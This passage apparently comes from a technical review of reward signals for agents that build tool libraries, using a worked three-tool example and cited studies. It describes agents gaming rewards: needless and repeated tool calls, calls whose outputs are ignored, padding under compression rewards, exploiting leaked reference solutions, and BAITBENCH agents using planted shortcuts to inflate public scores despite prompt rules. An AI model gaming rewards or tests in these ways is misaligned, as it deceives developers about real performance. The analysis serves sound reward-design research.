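None of these rewards directly includes a run without the library. GRPO compares each edit with the other edits in its group, so if all eight versions of a document make later tasks harder, the least harmful version still gets a positive advantage. Similarly, the better half of Feng and colleagues' whole-task libraries still did worse than no library. One remedy would be to leave the document unchanged in one of the eight trials. GRPO would then also compare the edits with making no edit, but it would have one fewer rewrite to learn from.

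## How the measures compare as training signals under gaming

The rewards in these training experiments came mostly from task results. A developer could instead reward an agent each time it reuses a tool, or based on how much worse it does without the tool. The same tools can lead to very different rewards under these methods, as an invented example shows.

### Three tools over 100 later tasks

Suppose an agent has made three tools and then works on 100 tasks. Without the tools, it solves each task with probability 0.5, except for six tasks with a rare file format, which it solves with probability 0.3.

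- **Tool A** is a thin wrapper around an ordinary command. The agent uses it in 80 tasks, and it changes nothing.
- **Tool B** reads the rare format. The agent uses it in the six tasks that need it, and its chance of success there rises to 0.9.
- **Tool C** is a general checklist (strictly a skill, since it is text). The agent loads it in 90 tasks. It raises the chance of success by 0.2 in ten of them and lowers it by 0.05 in the other 80.

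Per 100 tasks, B adds 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 successes, a total effect of +3.6 pp. C adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 successes and loses 80 × 0.05 = 4, a total effect of −2 pp.

| Tool | Reuse count (tasks) | Uses in tasks that succeed | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 0 pp |
| B | 6 | 5.4 | +3.6 pp |
| C | 90 | 43 | −2.0 pp |

The reuse count ranks C first, A second and B last, which is the reverse of their order by total effect. Counting only the uses in successful tasks doesn't help, because the agent would have solved about half of those tasks anyway. A single reward for the whole library would be +1.6 pp if the three effects are additive, and it would encourage the agent to make more tools like A and C as well as B.

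A comparison with and without the tool can also be misleading if it counts only the gains. *SkillTester* (2026), a method for assessing published skills, runs each task with and without the skill. A task earns credit if the agent invoked the skill and succeeded, and the run without it either failed or used more resources. If the agent succeeds without the skill but fails with it, the task earns no credit but also no penalty.

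As a training reward with one independent run per arm, and ignoring savings in resources, this rule would give C an expected 21.5 credits, A 20 and B 3.8. A's credits are all luck, because in a quarter of its 80 tasks the run without A fails and the run with A succeeds by chance. Subtracting a credit for each task where only the run without the tool succeeds changes the expected totals to −2 for C, 0 for A and 3.6 for B.

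### The price of the better signal

The total effect ranks the tools correctly, but a developer has to estimate it from runs that succeed or fail partly by chance. With *n* independent runs per arm and success near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}.$$

With 100 runs per arm, the standard error is about 7 pp, roughly twice B's effect, and B would look harmful in about 31% of such experiments. Reducing the standard error to 1.8 pp, half of B's effect, takes about 1,540 runs per arm, or 3,080 in total for one tool. Even then, a rule that requires a gain of two standard errors would miss B half the time. Measuring C's smaller effect with the same relative precision would take 5,000 runs per arm.

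Running both arms on the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in task difficulty cancel out. If 80% of the tasks always end the same way and the other 20% succeed half the time, a fifth as many runs are enough.

Reinforcement learning also doesn't need a conclusive test of each tool. If training produces 1,540 tools as useful as B and tests each with one run per arm, the average reward for making such tools is as precise as a 3,080-run test of one tool. Noise in the reward slows training. A reuse count is much less noisy, but it steadily pushes the agent towards C. Testing every decision conclusively would be impractical anyway. SkillRise's training includes up to 38,400 rewrites of its skill document, and testing each with 3,080 runs would take up to 118 million runs.

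The signals also arrive at different times. If the 100 tasks come in random order, the agent first uses A after one or two tasks and B after about 14. A discount of 0.6 per task, as in SkillRise, would shrink a reward that arrives 14 tasks later to less than a thousandth of its value. A test on held-out tasks can run as soon as the tool exists.

### Raising a count without adding value

None of the experiments described so far rewards agents for how often they reuse their own tools, so some of the ways to game such a reward are predictions. An agent could wrap ordinary commands in tools, as with tool A. It could also split one tool into several. If B became three functions that open, convert and tidy a file, its reuse count would rise from 6 to 18 with no change in results.

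Agents trained to use ready-made tools can learn to make needless calls. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to answer chemistry questions using tools. One version of the reward was the share of the correct calls that the model made, with no penalty for extra calls. Under this reward, the model learned to make 18.33 calls per question, compared with 3.15 in the reference solutions. Half of the model's calls were repeats, and 97% of attempts used up their budget without giving an answer.

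Dariani and colleagues fixed this by making the reward also depend on the share of the model's calls that were correct. The model then made 3.06 calls per question and always answered. This fix requires a list of the correct calls for each question, which nobody has for tools that an agent has just invented.

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that use tools to examine images. Rewarding every tool call, useful or not, led to very high call rates and many redundant actions, while rewarding only calls that contributed to the answer made the model so cautious that it explored little. A strict reward for tool making could have the same drawback, because an agent that gets no reward for a tool until it proves useful may stop experimenting.

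A common compromise is to reward tool calls only when the answer is right. In *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, each call adds 0.5% to the accuracy reward, up to 15%, and a wrong answer gets no bonus. But a correct answer earns 0.9045 after one call and 1.035 after 30, before any penalty for repetition, so an agent that needs only one search still gains from making more.

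Two studies of image tasks suggest that such bonuses mainly change how often models call tools. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that a bonus for successful tool use quickly made the model rely on its tools, but that raising usage to 100% brought only marginal gains. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that involved a tool call increased both the benefit and the harm from tool calls in one of the two models tested.

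*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) takes the opposite approach and gives no reward for tool calls. A language model judges whether a competent model could have answered without each call, and the agent loses reward for the unnecessary ones. This would deter the agent from calling A in 80 tasks, but it would also penalize calls to the log parser, which saves tokens on files that the agent could have read directly.

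People game usage counts too. The 4,000 faked downloads on the ClawHub registry apparently came from an experiment by Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher. According to The Stack, a technology news site, he inflated the download count of his own skill, which contained a deliberately harmless backdoor. The inflated count then led developers in seven countries to download it. The same thing could happen in an agent's library if its search favored popular tools, since a few needless calls to A would move it up the results and lead to more calls.

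### Calls made for show

An agent can also earn a high reward for well-formed tool calls and correct answers even when its reasoning doesn't depend on what the calls return. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*, which studies research agents that answer questions by searching the web and other sources.

When they retrained an existing agent with more tools, it made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool for reading web pages. This preference isn't necessarily gaming, since web search may be the most useful tool. Their other test, in which they replaced the text a tool returned with the single word "content", is more telling because the agent carried on as if it had found the information. The paper gives one example of this and describes it as typical.

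The reward in that experiment covered only format and correct answers. Calls for show can therefore appear without any reward for calling, which makes a reuse count even less reliable as evidence of value.

To discourage such calls, Ma and colleagues replace the evidence that the agent cites with irrelevant text during training, and reward the agent if it becomes less confident that the evidence helped. Together with rewards for valid citations and well-supported answers, this raised accuracy on one question set from 67.4% to 78.0%. The same check could detect an agent that calls a stored script and ignores the output. It wouldn't detect the problem with tool A, because the agent relies on A's output, even though an ordinary command would have returned the same thing.

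Agents can also game rewards that depend on a judge reading their work. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents on software and command-line tasks and rewarded them partly for completing intermediate stages. A language model checked some of the stages, and the agents learned to satisfy it by repeating commands that did nothing for the task, for instance when a stage called for several attempts at a fix.

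Wang and colleagues responded with an automatic check that gives each command −1 if it matches a known pattern of empty activity and 0 otherwise, so the agent can't gain reward by gaming the check. When they repeated a short training run without the check, the model solved 49.4% of the tasks in a software-repair benchmark, compared with 56.0% with the check. It also made 18.7% more tool calls, and its repeated commands rose by 66.8% over the untrained model. With the check, such repetition almost disappeared. These figures come from one run of each kind on a nine-billion-parameter model.

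This kind of penalty also suits reuse counts. A developer could penalize repeated or empty calls to stored tools and give no reward for other calls. The list of penalized patterns can only include gaming that someone has already noticed, so it would miss new tricks.

### Padding and repetition under a compression reward

An agent rewarded for saving symbols could pad its code first. Suppose it adds the same unneeded 12-symbol check to ten solutions, then stores the check as a routine with a 3-symbol call. By the earlier formula, it saves 78 symbols, but the finished code is 42 symbols longer than it would have been without the check, 12 for the definition and 30 for the calls.

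A score based on final length, like DreamCoder's, removes that incentive. But a language-model agent chooses how to solve a task, and it could prefer familiar methods because they compress well, even where an unusual method would work better. This is a prediction, and the closest evidence comes from the cooking game in ReuseRL, where storing common patterns was associated with solving fewer hard recipes, though nothing suggests that the agent was exploiting the reward.

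### Leaked answers

Held-out tasks don't protect against gaming if models can access the answers. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a mixture of coding, command-line and office tasks, and some of the environments accidentally contained reference solutions. In one early run, models used exposed solutions in 12.33% of their attempts at one type of coding task, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. Zhang and colleagues then removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files.

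Suppose an agent in such an environment stored a fourth tool, D, that finds exposed solutions. If the agent used D in 12 of the 100 tasks and passed all 12, instead of the 6 it would have passed without D, D's total effect would be +6 pp, more than B's. D's reuse count would be twice B's. Neither removing D nor testing it on held-out tasks from the same environment would reveal that its gains came from exposed solutions.

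A held-out set can also leak through repeated use. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), agents built prediction models for three artificial datasets and could raise their score on a public test set by exploiting a planted shortcut that did not work on a hidden set. Language-model judges found that 57.1% of runs across seven agents had used a shortcut to inflate the score, ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. A rule in the prompt against such shortcuts lowered the average by only 6.2 points.

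In one of the three datasets, the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could do better than 50%. The agents could still raise their public score by trying many solutions and keeping those that happened to match. The judges found cheating in 16.3% of these runs, and in those, public accuracy was typically 25 points higher than accuracy on the hidden set.

A developer who uses the same held-out tasks as a reward over thousands of updates gives the agent a similar opportunity. The agent learns a little about the tasks from each reward, and its library gradually fits them. The developer can counter this by drawing new tasks regularly, but then can't reuse old results for the arm without the tool.

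### An agent that comes to need its library

An agent can raise the measured total effect of its library by getting worse at tasks without it. Suppose the agent solves 60% of tasks both with and without the library, so the effect is zero. After training in which the library is always available, the agent still solves 60% of tasks with it but only 40% without it. The effect has risen to +20 percentage points, although the agent solves no more tasks than before.

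This can happen without any intent to deceive. If every training attempt includes the library, the model gets no practice without it, and knowledge it once applied directly may remain only in the stored files. None of the training experiments above used an ablation as the reward over a long run, so this too is a prediction.

The developer can prevent it by using a fixed reference for the arm without the library, such as a copy of the model saved before training. In the example, the reference would still solve 60%, and the reward would return to zero. But if ordinary practice raises the model to 70% without the library, the comparison wrongly attributes those ten points to the library. Training a second model without a library, as Ellis and colleagues did with DreamCoder, avoids both errors but roughly doubles the amount of training.

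### Duplicate tools and shared credit

Removing tools one at a time can undervalue good ones. If the agent has stored B twice under different names, removing one copy changes nothing, because the agent uses the other. Each copy scores zero, although together they are worth 3.6 pp. The method can also overvalue tools that work only as a pair, such as one that opens the rare format and one that converts it. Removing either loses the whole 3.6 pp, so their scores add up to 7.2 pp.

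The Shapley value, a method from game theory, fixes both errors by sharing the credit. It averages what each tool adds to the library over every order in which the tools could be added. Each copy of B comes before the other in half of the orders, where it adds 3.6 pp, and after it in the other half, where it adds nothing, so its value is 1.8 pp. The same calculation gives each half of the pair 1.8 pp.

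*What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to the parts of a single skill, such as its rules, examples and scripts. In skills with planted duplicates and pairs, removing one part at a time gave the duplicates zero value and counted the pairs' value twice, while the paper's method recovered the right values. In a real spreadsheet skill, removing either of two redundant parts barely affected the score, but removing both clearly lowered it.

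Across four benchmarks, the shared-credit values of a skill's parts added up to between 0.95 and 1.04 times the measured gain from the skill's content. The totals from removing one part at a time ranged from −10 to +4.4 times the gain. The contrast overstates the evidence for the shared-credit method, because its contributions along any one order add up to the gain almost by construction. The one-at-a-time totals also have very wide intervals, so noise may explain much of their error.

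A better test is whether the values help in editing a skill. When Li and colleagues removed parts from the lowest value upwards, the skill kept its score longer than when they used the one-at-a-time ranking, a language model's ranking or a random order. A model that used the values to shorten four skills kept 69% of the text on average, and scores fell by 1.3 points. On a mathematics benchmark the change was −4.8 points, with an interval from −14.5 to +4.8, so a real loss is possible.

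Shared credit needs many more runs than a simple ablation. In the paper's example, valuing a skill with 50 parts takes 40,800 runs, even with only ten orderings of the parts. Testing eight tasks at a time instead of 40, and stopping once the score matches that of the full skill, cuts this to roughly 1,860. *SkillShapley* (2026) values the steps of SkillsBench skills in a similar way and also looks for approximations that need fewer runs, because each combination of steps requires new ones.

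Sharing credit also gives agents a new way to game the reward. If credit goes to the decision that created each tool, an agent could copy B three times. Each of the four identical tools would then earn 0.9 pp, so the decisions that made the copies would get 2.7 pp in total. The developer has to merge duplicates before dividing the credit. *Agent Skills* (2026), a study of public skills, removed near-identical reposts before comparing how many skills people publish with how many they install. Copies with rewritten code are harder to find.

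### Testing a combined reward

A developer could combine the strengths of these measures by rewarding the total effect on held-out tasks, minus a penalty for the resources used, and using reuse counts only to decide how to allocate test runs.

The developer collects a pool of fresh tasks that resembles the agent's real work and runs the agent on it once to see which tasks involve each tool. The developer then runs those tasks again with and without the tool, and weights the gain by the tasks' share of the pool. Both sets of runs must be new, because reusing the run that sorted the tasks would bring back the false gain from Zhang's do-nothing module.

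The table below gives the number of runs per arm needed for a standard error of 1.8 percentage points in the total effect, assuming that a tool affects only the tasks that use it.

| Tool | Tasks drawn at random | Only tasks that use the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,540 | 990 |
| B | 1,540 | 4 |
| C | 1,540 | 1,250 |

The saving is very large for B, because its entire effect comes from large gains on a few tasks. A developer would want more than four runs in practice, but ten per arm are enough for a standard error of about 1 pp. The share of such tasks is also uncertain. If six tasks in a pool of 100 use the rare format, the estimated share has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, which adds an error of about 1.4 pp to the estimate of B's effect.

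For A and C, the counts save much less because the agent uses them nearly everywhere. Giving every tool the same small test would be a mistake because, with ten runs per arm, A's estimated effect would have a standard error of 18 percentage points and would exceed B's by chance about 42% of the time. Frequently used tools need more runs, but not all of them, because a developer who tests only the two most-used tools, C and A, would never discover B.

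Needless calls no longer raise the reward directly. If the agent calls B in 50 extra tasks where B does nothing, the share of tasks that use B rises but the average gain over those tasks falls, so the product of the two stays at 3.6 pp. The calls would still use up test runs, and penalizing the agent for the tokens they use discourages that.

Penalizing resource use requires a conversion rate between resources and success. Suppose the developer values 1,000 tokens per task at 0.5 pp of success. The log parser saved a net 240 tokens per task and prevented no failures, so its score is +0.12 pp instead of zero, which is far less than the 1.8 pp of noise in the success term. Ignoring small differences in success would make the parser's saving visible, but it would also hide the harm that C does.

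The design also cannot measure small effects on tasks that don't use a tool. If the presence of B's description lowered success by 1 percentage point on the other 94 tasks, the loss would cancel about a quarter of B's gain, and detecting it for a single tool would take around 20,000 runs per arm. Occasionally removing the whole library would reveal the combined harm from all the tools.

New tools have no usage record, so the developer needs another way to choose their tests. Matching tools to tests by topic isn't reliable. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) compared five public skills for each of 23 tasks in three agent configurations, and the skills' pass rates differed in 27 of the 69 comparisons. Some skills matched the topic but left key steps to the agent. In one configuration, choosing skills by the steps they supply raised the first-choice skill's pass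 rate from 14.5% to 20.3%.

The combined reward also doesn't measure safety, so a tool that raises success and secretly copies passwords would earn full credit. *SkillAudit* (2026) notes that a skill's usefulness varies with the agent, and assesses usefulness, cost and security risks separately. For training, this separation suggests that a tool should have to meet a safety condition before it earns any reward, so that a large gain can't offset a security flaw.

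### Cost, noise, delay and gaming

The table compares the measures as rewards for making one tool. "Observed" means researchers have seen the behavior under a similar reward, but not with tools the agent made itself.

| Measure | Extra runs | Noise | Delay | Ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse count | None | Low | Until the agent uses the tool (about 14 tasks for B) | Needless calls (observed), wrappers and splitting (predicted) |
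| Reuse in successful tasks | None | Moderate | Same as the reuse count | Calls on tasks the agent would solve anyway (predicted) |
| Compression | None | Low | Until a batch of solutions is complete | Padding and repetitive solutions (predicted) |
| Success on later tasks | None, if those attempts also train the solver | High | One or more tasks | Leaked answers (observed) |
| Gain on held-out tasks | From a few to thousands, depending on the tasks | High for small effects | None | Leaked answers and overused test sets (observed) |
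| Removing one tool | About 3,080 for B | High | None on held-out tasks, otherwise the length of the stream | Dependence on the library (predicted) |
| Shared credit | Several times as many as removing one tool | High | Same as removing one tool | Copies of a good tool (predicted) |
| Combined reward | About 8 for B and 2,500 for C | Low for rare, strong tools and high for common, weak ones | One run through the pool | Leaked answers (observed), calls that use up test runs (predicted) |
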